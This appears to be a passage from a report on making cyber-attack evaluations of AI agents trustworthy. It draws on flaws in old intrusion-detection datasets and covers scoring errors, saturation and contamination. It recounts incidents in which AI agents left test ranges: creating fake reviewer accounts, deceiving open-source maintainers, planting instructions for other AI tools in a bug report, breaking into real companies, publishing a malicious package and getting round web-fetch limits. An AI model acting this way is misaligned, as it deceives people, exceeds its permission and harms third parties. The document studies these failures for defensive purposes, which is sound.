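The published counts do not show whether any row in the training table appears under both the normal and attack labels. After removing duplicates, Tavallaee and colleagues counted 812,814 normal rows and 262,178 attack rows, which add up to their total of 1,074,992. The counts would add up this way if no row had both labels, but also if the researchers had treated the label as part of the row when removing duplicates. Anyone preparing a dataset can check by grouping the rows by their features alone and counting the groups with more than one label.

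In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) found similar problems in CICIDS2017, a later and widely used collection of simulated traffic. They found faults in how its makers had generated the traffic, grouped packets into connections, calculated features and assigned labels, and their corrections rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records. For example, the software sometimes closed a connection too early and treated its last few packets as a new connection, which is a form of McHugh's unit-of-analysis problem.

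### False successes and false failures

A cyber range has no label for each packet, but its success records can be wrong in similar ways:

| Error | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False success | The log shows a success, but the agent did not do the task | The agent reads the flag over a connection that the builders forgot to close |
| False failure | The log shows a failure, but the task or the marking was at fault | A server on the only route did not start |
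| Wrong step credit | The number of steps does not match how far the agent got | An agent finds an administrator's password early and gets no credit for the steps it no longer needs |

Zhu and colleagues found two faults in CVE-Bench that produced false successes, and measured their effects. A marking error, which inflated scores by 32.5%, distorted the results far more than an unintended path to a server, so evaluators should check the program that awards success as carefully as the network.

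The effect of such errors depends on how often the agent really succeeds. Let *p* be the true success rate, *f* the share of failed runs that the marking wrongly passes, and *m* the share of successful runs that it misses. The recorded success rate is then

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If the marking records every genuine success but also passes 5% of failures, a model with a true success rate of 10% appears to succeed 14.5% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 80% rises only to 81%. False successes distort the results of weak models most. A model that always fails would still have a 40% chance of at least one recorded success in ten runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This is a serious problem on a range like "The Last Ones", where one genuine completion is enough to establish that a model can do the attack. Evaluators should confirm every first success by hand before publishing it.

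False failures mainly hide the ability of strong models. In the benchmark where 13 of 46 browser tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could have scored at most 72%. Every model fails a broken task, so it is easy to mistake for a hard one.

The credit given for individual steps can be wrong even when the final result is right. McHugh noted that some attacks work whatever the order of their steps, and that a detector can allow for this. The program that records an agent's progress should allow for it too. It could test for what the agent has gained, such as a password or control of a server, rather than for a particular command. This would still not cover routes that the builders never imagined. On "Zero Energy", where AISI had planted no route, a log of planned steps would have been empty.

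### The incident at AISI in July 2026

The most serious published case of a faulty cyber test began with an experiment to compare a new range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs, and asked them to find a protected piece of data. The agents worked in virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems. AISI gave them Internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

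On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where Internet traffic comes from. They soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alert and then searched the transcripts for other actions outside the test's limits.

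According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the attack began when an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words connected with its task and found a project that it apparently took for part of the exercise. The agent created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer of its proposed change to the project, emailed both maintainers under invented names, and hid instructions for other people's AI coding tools in a bug report. When somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

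Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds the number of Mythos 5 runs involved, which completes the count:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine runs (21%), but these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Resetting the range between runs could not have prevented this, because the material was on a third-party website.

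### Why the agents left the range

AISI describes the event as a security incident, but it was also a failure of validation, because some agents did not receive the task that AISI meant to set. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that every solution required going beyond the permitted task. Drawing on the technical report, a reader's comment under *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), on Bruce Schneier's security blog, attributes the error to agents on the harder range sometimes receiving the other range's instructions. The same comment says that AISI told the agents not to give up if their first approach failed. An agent whose task seemed impossible was therefore encouraged to try something else, and it had an open connection to the Internet.

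The instructions also did not forbid using the Internet to attack or deceive outsiders. AISI had thought such a rule unnecessary for models trained to behave well. Willison, a software developer, found the result "entirely unsurprising" given that the network was open and the safeguards were off. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

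The faulty instructions do not fully explain the agent's behaviour. AISI reports that in some runs it behaved the same way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. In a follow-up study that supports this caveat, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

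The targets in these copies were simulated, so the model's conclusion was true even where its reasons were bad. The mismatch between its answers and its actions is therefore more informative. It suggests that correct instructions would have removed one cause of the incident without making the range safe.

### A false statement about the Internet

Anthropic had found a different mismatch between instructions and environment a few days before AISI's report. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tasks in which Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without Internet access. The models did have Internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tasks.

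| | AISI's ranges | Anthropic's tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Instructions about it | No rule to leave outsiders alone | A false statement that there was no access |
| Problem with the task | Some agents believed that no permitted solution existed | In two of the three incidents, agents had trouble reaching the intended target |
| Runs affected | 10 of 122 | 6 of 141,006 in the first review |

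Anthropic's 141,006 runs were all the cyber runs in which the company believed that Claude could have reached the Internet, while AISI's 122 came from a single experiment, so the last row does not mean that Anthropic's tests were thousands of times safer.

In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not easily reach the fictional company, it broke into the real one and obtained several hundred rows of data. In another run, a document inside the simulation told new employees to install a software package that did not exist. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name in a real public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

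These failures began with ordinary details of the fictional scenario, which a range builder can check. Company names should not match real websites, and the simulated network can use address endings such as ".test", which nobody can register on the public Internet. Any software package the scenario mentions should exist on a registry inside the range. These precautions matter even on a sealed network, since the seal may fail.

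### Forms, fees and shortened links

Agents can also exceed their permission on websites they are allowed to visit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

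These milder cases show two gaps in a list of permitted websites. An agent may have good reason to read a page but no permission to submit the form on it, so the scope has to cover actions as well as websites. If a shortened link can bypass a limit built into one tool, evaluators also need a limit in the network that applies to every program the agent runs.

### Solving each task before the test

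Before any model attempts a task, a person should solve it by the intended route. AISI now plans to check that its tasks are correctly specified and can be solved this way. The person doing the check should start with the same text, tools and account that the agent will get, because a designer who already knows the route could complete the range without noticing that the instructions are for a different range.

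One successful solution does not show that a task can be solved in later runs if the set-up can change between them, as AISI's instructions evidently did. A program should check before every run that the instructions match the version of the range. After each rebuild, a script could also follow the known route from beginning to end. This would also test the scoring, because the log should show exactly the steps the script completed, whether it finishes or stops early.

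Builders cannot run this check on a range without a planned route, such as "Zero Energy". They can still confirm that the goal exists, the servers respond and the program recognises success when a tester with full access puts the network in the final state. But until somebody succeeds without that access, a failed attempt may mean only that no route to the goal exists.

Giving agents an accepted way to report that a task seems broken would also help. Evaluators could then pause the run and inspect it, instead of recording a failure or leaving the agent to try increasingly drastic solutions. Some agents would probably use the option to avoid difficult work, so a person would have to check each report.

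### Grading a sample twice

A second person should grade a sample of transcripts without knowing the first verdict or, if possible, the model's name. The sample should include recorded failures as well as successes, because some successful runs may have been wrongly marked as failures.

Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading when successes are rare. Suppose two people each grade the same 100 runs and each passes ten, but only six of these are the same runs. They agree on 92% of the runs, although they agree on only six of the 14 that either of them passed. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

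κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both had passed runs at random at their usual rates. Here *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is about 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. With a result like this, the graders should work out where their definitions of success differ before they mark any more runs.

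A small sample without errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. If the second grader finds nothing wrong in 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the true error rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Checking every recorded success and a random sample of failures is often a better use of time than sampling both equally.

The sample must also come from a complete list of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first review relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had Internet access. A fourth incident, from January, was among them, and careful grading would not have caught it because the graders never received those transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs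 of Internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million selected by the scan, and found no further incident as serious as the four it already knew about.

AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work through long runs and check their interpretation against the transcript. It may make a second grading practical, but the two graders still have to reach their verdicts separately.

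### Stating the scope and enforcing it

An AI range needs a security policy so that the agent knows what it may attack, just as the DARPA evaluations needed one so that everyone knew what counted as an attack. The instructions should name the permitted machines and accounts, forbid contact with real people, and tell the agent to stop if it reaches anything else. They should also describe the environment truthfully. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the Internet if its instructions had made clear which systems were in scope.

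A written rule still relies on the agent to follow it, and Mythos 5's behaviour in the simulated copies is a good reason not to depend on that. UK AISI accepts in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The network should therefore block every outside connection that the evaluators have not specifically allowed. AISI had given agents Internet access partly so that they could download tools, but a local copy of the usual tools would meet most of that need. Blocking access would make the test somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker can search the web for help during an attack.

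Evaluators also have to test the barrier. Before each series of runs, they can try to reach outside addresses from the agent's own machine by every route they can think of and confirm that every attempt fails. Anthropic believes careful checks of this kind would have exposed its open connection sooner.

Monitoring adds protection where the barrier has a gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected Internet access. The classifier blocks such an action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Only general security monitoring revealed the AISI incident, and by then the malicious change was public.

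Evaluators need a rule for counting runs that are stopped early. Dropping a run is reasonable after an infrastructure fault, but if evaluators dropped runs stopped for going out of scope, a model that often does so would be scored only on its better-behaved attempts. Counting these runs as failures has the same drawback as counting cheats as failures. Evaluators should instead publish the number of stopped runs next to the success rate, along with any out-of-scope attempts that the network blocked.

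## Checking the mix of tasks and its age

A test can record every result correctly and still give a misleading score because of the tasks it contains. Many may be near-copies, most may be too easy, or their solutions may have been online for years. KDD Cup 99 was full of duplicate and easy rows, and researchers went on using it long after critics had pointed out these flaws.

### Copies in KDD Cup 99

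Tavallaee and colleagues kept only one copy of each distinct row in KDD Cup 99, which shrank the training table by 78% and the test table by 75%. Most of the removed rows were attacks, because a flood opens thousands of connections that look identical across the table's 41 features. In the test table, each distinct attack row appeared 8.5 times on average, compared with 1.3 times for each distinct normal row.

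Removing the copies changes what counts as a good score. A program that answers "attack" to everything has no skill at all, but it would have scored 80.5% on the original test table:

| | Original test table | Without duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rows | 311,027 | 77,289 |
| Attack rows | 250,436 | 29,378 |
| Score for always answering "attack" | 80.5% | 38.0% |
| Score for always answering "normal" | 19.5% | 62.0% |
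| Rows that all 21 trained classifiers got right | 86.6% | 83.4% |

The last row comes from an experiment on how hard the rows were to classify. Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven common machine-learning methods on three random samples of 50,000 training rows each, then had the 21 classifiers label both tables. All 21 classifiers correctly labeled the same 98% of the training rows and the same 87%, almost, of the test rows. Many researchers had tested their detectors on part of the training table, where an off-the-shelf method could hardly score below 98%. On the proper test table, the methods' scores could differ only within the range from about 87% to 100%.

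Duplicates explain little of this. Even without them, all 21 classifiers were right on 83% of the test rows, so most of the distinct rows were easy too.

The copies could also lower a score sharply. In a later experiment, a support vector machine, one of the seven methods, got only 65% of the original test table right, which is worse than always answering "attack". Tavallaee and colleagues traced this to a single misclassified row that occurred very often. A row with 50,000 copies, for example, would account for 16 percentage points. The three support vector machines in the first experiment must each have scored at least 86.6%, so a different training sample was apparently enough to change how the method classified that row.

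A flood produces thousands of similar connections, so the copies were not errors. But because every row counts as a separate case, classifiers learned to focus on floods and neglect the rare attacks that give an intruder control of a machine, which usually do more harm.

### How Tavallaee and colleagues built NSL-KDD

Tavallaee and colleagues published a replacement called NSL-KDD. They removed the duplicates, grouped the remaining rows by how many of the 21 classifiers had labelled them correctly, and kept a smaller share of the bigger groups. If a group made up a share *s* of the distinct rows, they kept a share of about 1 − *s* of it. For the test set, this gave:

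| Classifiers that were right | Share of the distinct rows | Share of the group kept | Share of the new test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | 0.8% | 99.3% | 2.6% |
| 6–10 | 1.1% | 98.9% | 3.7% |
| 11–15 | 4.6% | 95.4% | 15.0% |
| 16–20 | 10.2% | 89.9% | 31.3% |
| All 21 | 83.4% | 16.6% | 47.4% |

The share of rows that every classifier got right fell from 83% to 47%, so scores spread out more. A harder version left out those rows entirely. Researchers had been drawing their own samples from KDD Cup 99, but the new sets were small enough to use whole, with 125,973 rows for training and 22,544 for testing. *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set* (Engen, Vincent and Phalp, 2011) found that differences between the available subsets helped explain why published results disagreed.

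NSL-KDD is better for ranking detectors, but its scores are harder to interpret. Tavallaee and colleagues chose its rows for their difficulty, so 90% accuracy on NSL-KDD does not mean 90% accuracy on any real or simulated traffic. Their method also kept nearly every row that most classifiers got wrong, which raised the share of such rows in the test set from 1.9% to 6.3%. Some of these rows may be mislabeled rather than hard to classify.

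Resampling could not fix the traffic itself. Tavallaee and colleagues argued that the table did not contain the artefacts Mahoney and Chan had found, because none of its features recorded the time-to-live values, source addresses or window sizes that revealed attacks. They accepted that NSL-KDD still had other problems McHugh had raised and might not represent real networks well. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) reports that classifiers still performed poorly on the rarest attack classes in NSL-KDD, and that further rebalancing of the classes improved the results.

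### The mix of attacks in 1998

McHugh noted that the original 1998 DARPA data contained similar numbers of attacks in each of the four classes, although probes were by far the most commonly reported attacks on real networks. He thought an overall detection rate calculated from this mix was very unlikely to reflect performance in the field.

Two invented detectors show how much this can matter:

| Class | Attacks in the 1998 data | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
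| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User to root | 114 | 20% | 80% |
| Remote to local | 34 | 30% | 60% |
| Denial of service | 99 | 60% | 60% |
| Probe | 64 | 90% | 30% |
| Overall, 1998 mix | 311 | 48% | 61% |
| Overall, if 90% of attacks were probes | – | 85% | 34% |

Detector B does better than the other detector on the 1998 mix but much worse on a network where nearly all attacks are probes. The overall figures aren't enough to decide which one to buy, because a probe does little harm in itself, while a user-to-root attack can give the attacker control of a whole machine. An organisation might reasonably prefer B even though it misses most attacks. McHugh suggested that classifying attacks by the damage they could do might have served the sponsors better.

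According to McHugh, the laboratory's staff played down the overall rate in discussion, but DARPA clearly wanted a single number for comparing systems. The conversion to KDD Cup 99 then changed the mix again. Denial of service accounted for 32% of the attacks in the 1998 data, but Tavallaee and colleagues cite a finding that two kinds of flood, smurf and neptune, made up over 71% of the KDD test table. They also cite researchers who split the full dataset into ten equal parts and found that four contained only smurf.

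### Near-identical tasks and easy tasks in AI tests

A suite of hacking tasks for AI models is unlikely to contain exact copies, but its builders may make several tasks from one template. Imagine a suite of 40 tasks, consisting of ten templates with four variants each. A model that can exploit the flaw in one variant will probably manage the others. If ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same template and *m* is the number of variants, the suite is worth only about

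40 / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With four variants and a correlation of 0.5, that is 16. For a model that solves half the tasks, the 95% margin of error grows from about 15 percentage points either way to about 25. The resampling that AISI uses for its error bars could allow for this by drawing whole families of tasks instead of single ones.

Evaluators can look for such families in the results as well as in the task designs. If every model either solves both tasks in a pair or fails both, the second task adds little information. A family can also cause the kind of accident that happened to the support vector machine, for example if a model cannot open a file format that all the variants use.

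Easy tasks distort an average even when they are all different. AISI sorts its short cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 tasks in its July 2026 comparison, 18 were for technical people without security training, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years' experience. A model that solved all but the expert tasks would score 89%. If its successor also solved half of the expert tasks, the average would rise by less than six points, even though the advance could be alarming.

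AISI deals with this by examining each level separately. It found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels, which is much better evidence of similar ability than two similar averages would be. Giving the four levels equal weight in the average would also make expert tasks count for more, but someone would have to justify the weights, as with the four classes of attack in 1998.

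### When a suite no longer separates models

A test is saturated when every good model passes nearly all of it, so it is no longer useful for comparing them. KDD Cup 99 was nearly saturated from the start because ordinary methods did well on most of it. AI test suites become saturated because the models improve so fast.

By May 2026, AISI's short tasks had largely become too easy to measure how capable the strongest models were. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to 80%. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even under the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. Without the cap, success rates stayed too high across the range of tasks for AISI to calculate the 80% length.

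Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve 80% of all possible tasks of this length would still have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of solving all six tasks chosen at random. The task lengths are uncertain too, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the suite and relied on estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks.

This matters to governments, which want to know how fast the danger is growing. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. With any single model left out, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend, but AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its longest tasks were too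 short to show where these models begin to fail.

Public benchmarks have also aged. Irregular reports that success on Cybench rose from single digits to nearly 100% in about two years. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater of Armadin, a company that sells attack testing by AI agents, as saying that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The agents had extra training and help from human experts, so this result shows how quickly a determined company can raise its scores rather than what an ordinary model can do.

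A saturated suite still supports the claim that a model can do everything in it, which a government may need to know. To rank models, evaluators could follow Tavallaee and colleagues in recording how many models solve each task and replacing the tasks that every model solves. They should not automatically keep every task that no model solves, because some may be broken. Even a new, hard test may separate only some models, as "Zero Energy" did.

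### Scoring scenarios by their hardest steps

A step count on a cyber range can be full of easy steps, just as an average can be full of easy tasks. One way to deal with this is to rate the steps by difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes an early version (0.5) of a system for doing so. Irregular sells evaluations to AI developers and has its own suite of multi-stage scenarios, so it benefits if others decide that single tasks are no longer enough.

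SOLVE+ rates a scenario, not a model. Before any model attempts the scenario, its designers divide it into steps and rate each step from 0 to 10 on five abilities:

- finding vulnerabilities
- writing exploits
- gathering information
- avoiding detection
- deceiving people

They rate a sixth, planning, once for the whole scenario. Scores reflect the human skill required. A newcomer to security research could do work that scores below 4, and work that scores 9 or more calls for one of the best researchers.

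The five ratings *c*₁ to *c*₅ combine into a score for the step:

ln(*e*<sup>*c*₁</sup> + *e*<sup>*c*₂</sup> + … + *e*<sup>*c*₅</sup> − 4).

Subtracting 4 ensures that abilities rated 0 add nothing. The exponentials let the highest rating dominate, so a step rated 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2. The same kind of formula combines the *n* step scores into a score for the scenario, with a fifth of the planning rating *P* added at the end:

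*P*/5 + ln(*e*<sup>*s*₁</sup> + … + *e*<sup>*s*ₙ</sup> − (*n* − 1)).

A scenario with nine steps of difficulty 1 and one of difficulty 7 has an average difficulty of 1.6, but the formula gives 7.0 before planning. If the designers added twenty more steps of difficulty 1, the average would fall to 1.2, but the formula would still give 7.0. Designers therefore cannot change the result much by padding a scenario with easy steps.

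Several steps of similar difficulty, however, make an exercise harder than any one of them. Irregular's worked example is a ten-step exercise that imitates APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step, moving to a second computer with stolen credentials, scores only 3.4, which is in the range for newcomers. The whole exercise scores 5.4, a level that requires an experienced researcher. Planning adds about 0.8 of the difference, and the other nine steps add 1.2. The result still depends somewhat on how the designers divide the exercise into steps. Splitting a step of difficulty 3.0 into two that each still rate 3.0 raises the combined score to 3.7.

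Irregular recommends publishing the score of every step along with the total, which would make a stalled run easier to interpret. A model that stops at a step rated 8 has met a hard problem, but one that stops at a step rated 2 may have had trouble with its tools or lost track of its plan.

The ratings are subjective, as Irregular acknowledges, though it tries to limit this with written descriptions of what each rating means and a review by a second person. The ratings also measure difficulty for people, and AISI has found that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. Evaluators could test the ratings by checking whether models fail more often on the steps that SOLVE+ rates as harder. Even if models do not, the ratings may help evaluators judge how much a model could help a criminal who lacks the skill for a step.

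### How long the old datasets lasted

McHugh warned in 2000 that the DARPA data might have a lasting influence on how people built intrusion detectors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reports that many researchers relied on KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD for more than two decades.

Engen and colleagues said researchers kept using the old data because there was no better public data. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* adds that researchers with a complicated new algorithm were reluctant to start again on data that nobody else had used. Each result published on KDD Cup 99 gave other researchers another reason to use it.

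Usage has since fallen, at least at leading security conferences. Goldschmidt and Chudá examined 45 papers from these conferences between 2020 and 2023 and found that three used NSL-KDD and one used KDD Cup 99. Surveys that cover less selective publications or longer periods still rank the two among the most popular datasets. The University of New Brunswick lists NSL-KDD as currently unavailable on its website, but the dataset's terms allow anyone to host a copy.

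Researchers continued to ignore known faults after better datasets appeared. CICIDS2017 was the most popular public dataset in the 45 papers, and most of the researchers who used it chose the original version, although a corrected one was available. Publishing a correction is evidently not enough if the old version remains easy to download.

Abdelnabi and colleagues use this history as a warning for AI security benchmarks. They write that intrusion detection datasets from the early 1990s remained in wide use for over a decade, despite becoming obsolete within two years. They probably mean the DARPA data and KDD Cup 99, in which case the date is wrong, because Lincoln Laboratory made the recordings in 1998 and 1999. The mistake does not affect their argument, and "over a decade" if anything understates how long the datasets were used.

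### Old vulnerabilities and published solutions

The DARPA data aged because networks and attacks changed while the recordings stayed the same. AI tests age in the same way, because companies patch old flaws and new kinds appear. The answers to a test may also be in a language model's training data, a problem that hardly affected detectors reading packets.

Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary benchmark released in 2024 and built from flaws in open-source programs. By 2026 the maintainers have fixed most of the flaws, and blog posts explain how to exploit them. A model trained in 2026 scores much higher than its predecessors, partly because it was trained on the explanations. A model can also obtain answers during the test. In BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, agents that had processed about 30 million tokens began to recognise that they were being tested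 and searched online for the benchmark's specification.

Keeping solutions out of the training data may not be enough to prevent inflated scores. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe "bench-maxxing", in which developers train models on the format of a benchmark and its test environment. They hypothesize that general knowledge of how capture-the-flag tasks work could raise a model's scores even on tasks it has never seen.

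Evaluators can estimate the effect by comparing old public tasks with new unpublished ones that take people equally long. They also need an older model, trained before either set appeared, in case the new tasks are simply harder. These figures are invented:

| | Old public tasks solved | New unpublished tasks solved | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Newer model | 80% | 55% | 25 points |

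Judging by the older model's scores, the new tasks are about five points harder. The other 20 points of the newer model's gap would then be an estimate of how much it gained from published solutions. This estimate is rough because the newer model may have improved most at the kinds of task that were popular when the old set appeared.

Remembering a published exploit is not always cheating. Many real servers run software with flaws that have been public for years, and a model that knows how to exploit them would be useful to a criminal. A high score on old vulnerabilities can be good evidence that a model threatens badly maintained networks, but it is poor evidence that the model can find a flaw nobody has described. Evaluators should therefore report results on known and new vulnerabilities separately.

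### Refreshing a test without losing the series

Replacing old tasks makes scores harder to compare. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that continual updates would keep a dataset realistic, but a fair comparison between systems requires data that stays the same. If evaluators change the tasks every year, they cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or an easier test.

McHugh relayed a warning from Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in software that detects spoken words. Moshier had compared techniques on shared recordings and found the results generally invalid, because a different set of recordings gave a different outcome. The results became stable only once the collection was much larger. A model that overtakes its rival on a refreshed suite may likewise owe its lead to the choice of tasks.

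The main options each have a cost:

| Approach | Advantage | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed public tasks | Anyone can repeat the test and compare results over the years | Solutions spread and the tasks go out of date |
| Held-out tasks | Models are less likely to have seen the answers | Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks |
| New rounds every few months | Tasks stay current | Scores from different rounds are hard to compare |
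| Tasks generated by AI agents | New tasks are cheap and can get harder as models improve | The generator may share the blind spots of the models being tested |
| Live systems | The targets are real and up to date | Tests can do damage, and nobody can repeat them exactly |

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is an example of held-out tasks. Its designers study real incidents, work out the attackers' decisions, and build new, private networks around those decisions. Keeping the networks private protects the answers, but outsiders have to trust Irregular's claim that the networks are realistic, much as McHugh had to trust Lincoln Laboratory's claim about its traffic. Private tasks also do not stay unseen forever, since every developer whose model is tested may end up with transcripts. The US government is going further towards secrecy. Axios reported in July 2026 that federal agencies had until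 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models.

Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods statisticians update as people's shopping changes. New tasks could come from databases of recently disclosed vulnerabilities or from regular competitions. As a practical compromise, they suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and adding a live set of recent ones.

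AISI already does part of this. Its suite of short tasks has grown to 96, but it used a fixed subset of 70 for the July comparison so that it could include earlier results. It also checked the conclusion on all 96 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. Without this check, readers could not tell whether the result depended on the older selection of tasks and the small budget.

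The small token budget helps keep AISI's series stable. AISI retains the cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. But recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the cap understates their capabilities more than it did those of earlier models. AISI has found that raising such caps changes how fast the frontier appears to advance. A series run under fixed conditions can therefore become less informative over time about what an attacker could do, even if its tasks still separate the models.

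Statisticians link an old price index to a new one by measuring both baskets in the same period. Evaluators can likewise run several models on both the old and the new suite before they retire the old one. If a model solves 60% of the old tasks and 40% of the new ones, a later model that solves 55% of the new ones is better than the first, although 55% looks like a decline from 60%. Evaluators need several models because a single one might be unusually good at the old tasks. They also need to run them while scores on the old suite still differ between models. If all the models score close to 100% on it, evaluators can learn almost nothing about how much harder the new suite is.

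## Testing with defenders present

Results on even hard, up-to-date tasks provide little evidence about attacks on well-protected companies if nobody is defending the simulated network. AISI acknowledged in April 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders and that agents were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI already knew about this gap in February 2025, when Ghanem spoke of adding defensive tools to its ranges. By April 2026 it had a more pressing reason to add them, because undefended ranges would soon be too easy to measure differences between the best models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response and endpoint detection, which is software on each computer that looks for signs of an attack.

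RAND made a similar recommendation in June. After Claude models solved each of their capture-the-flag tasks in under an hour, Sperisen and colleagues concluded that tests probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warned that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. They also pointed out that tests of attack alone don't measure how AI helps defenders.

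Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest range, had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. The two Astra models' successes there therefore show that they can get past those controls, but not that they can avoid detection or keep their access once somebody starts looking for them. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. A monitored version with the same mistake would leave out some of the alerts that an intruder might set off on the way in. AISI plans to test starts outside and inside the network separately.

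### Results from defended networks

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders worked during the attack, and could change settings and remove intruders as well as watch. The researchers tried three arrangements on MHBench, an open-source range platform: one defender at a critical point in the network, one on every machine, and one with full control of all the machines. The MHBench results below are for whichever arrangement worked best.

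| Network | Attacker's result without a defender | With a defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MHBench, 6 hosts | All flags | No flags |
| MHBench, 30 hosts | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 hosts | No hosts |
| Company scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 defending | 11 of 13 hosts | 45% fewer, or about 6 |
| Company scenario, the smaller model alias2-mini defending | 11 of 13 hosts | 11 of 13 hosts |

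In the company scenario, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but this made no difference to the number of hosts lost. It never changed the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the systems it was defending. A test that measured only the time to the first alarm would have wrongly ranked alias2-mini above Opus 4.6.

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can keep their access to a system after breaking into it. Switching on the systems' built-in security controls cut the agents' success rates across 128 tasks by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points. With the controls on, the agents succeeded on 5.5% to 13.3% of tasks, even with three attempts at each. They often mistook a refusal by a security policy for an ordinary error and repeated the blocked command with small changes instead of trying another method. These controls need no analyst because they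 block a forbidden action whoever attempts it.

Defences make a large difference in these tests. It is harder to say how much of that difference would carry over to a working company, because many people there do things that can look like an attack.

### A detection benchmark inside the capability test

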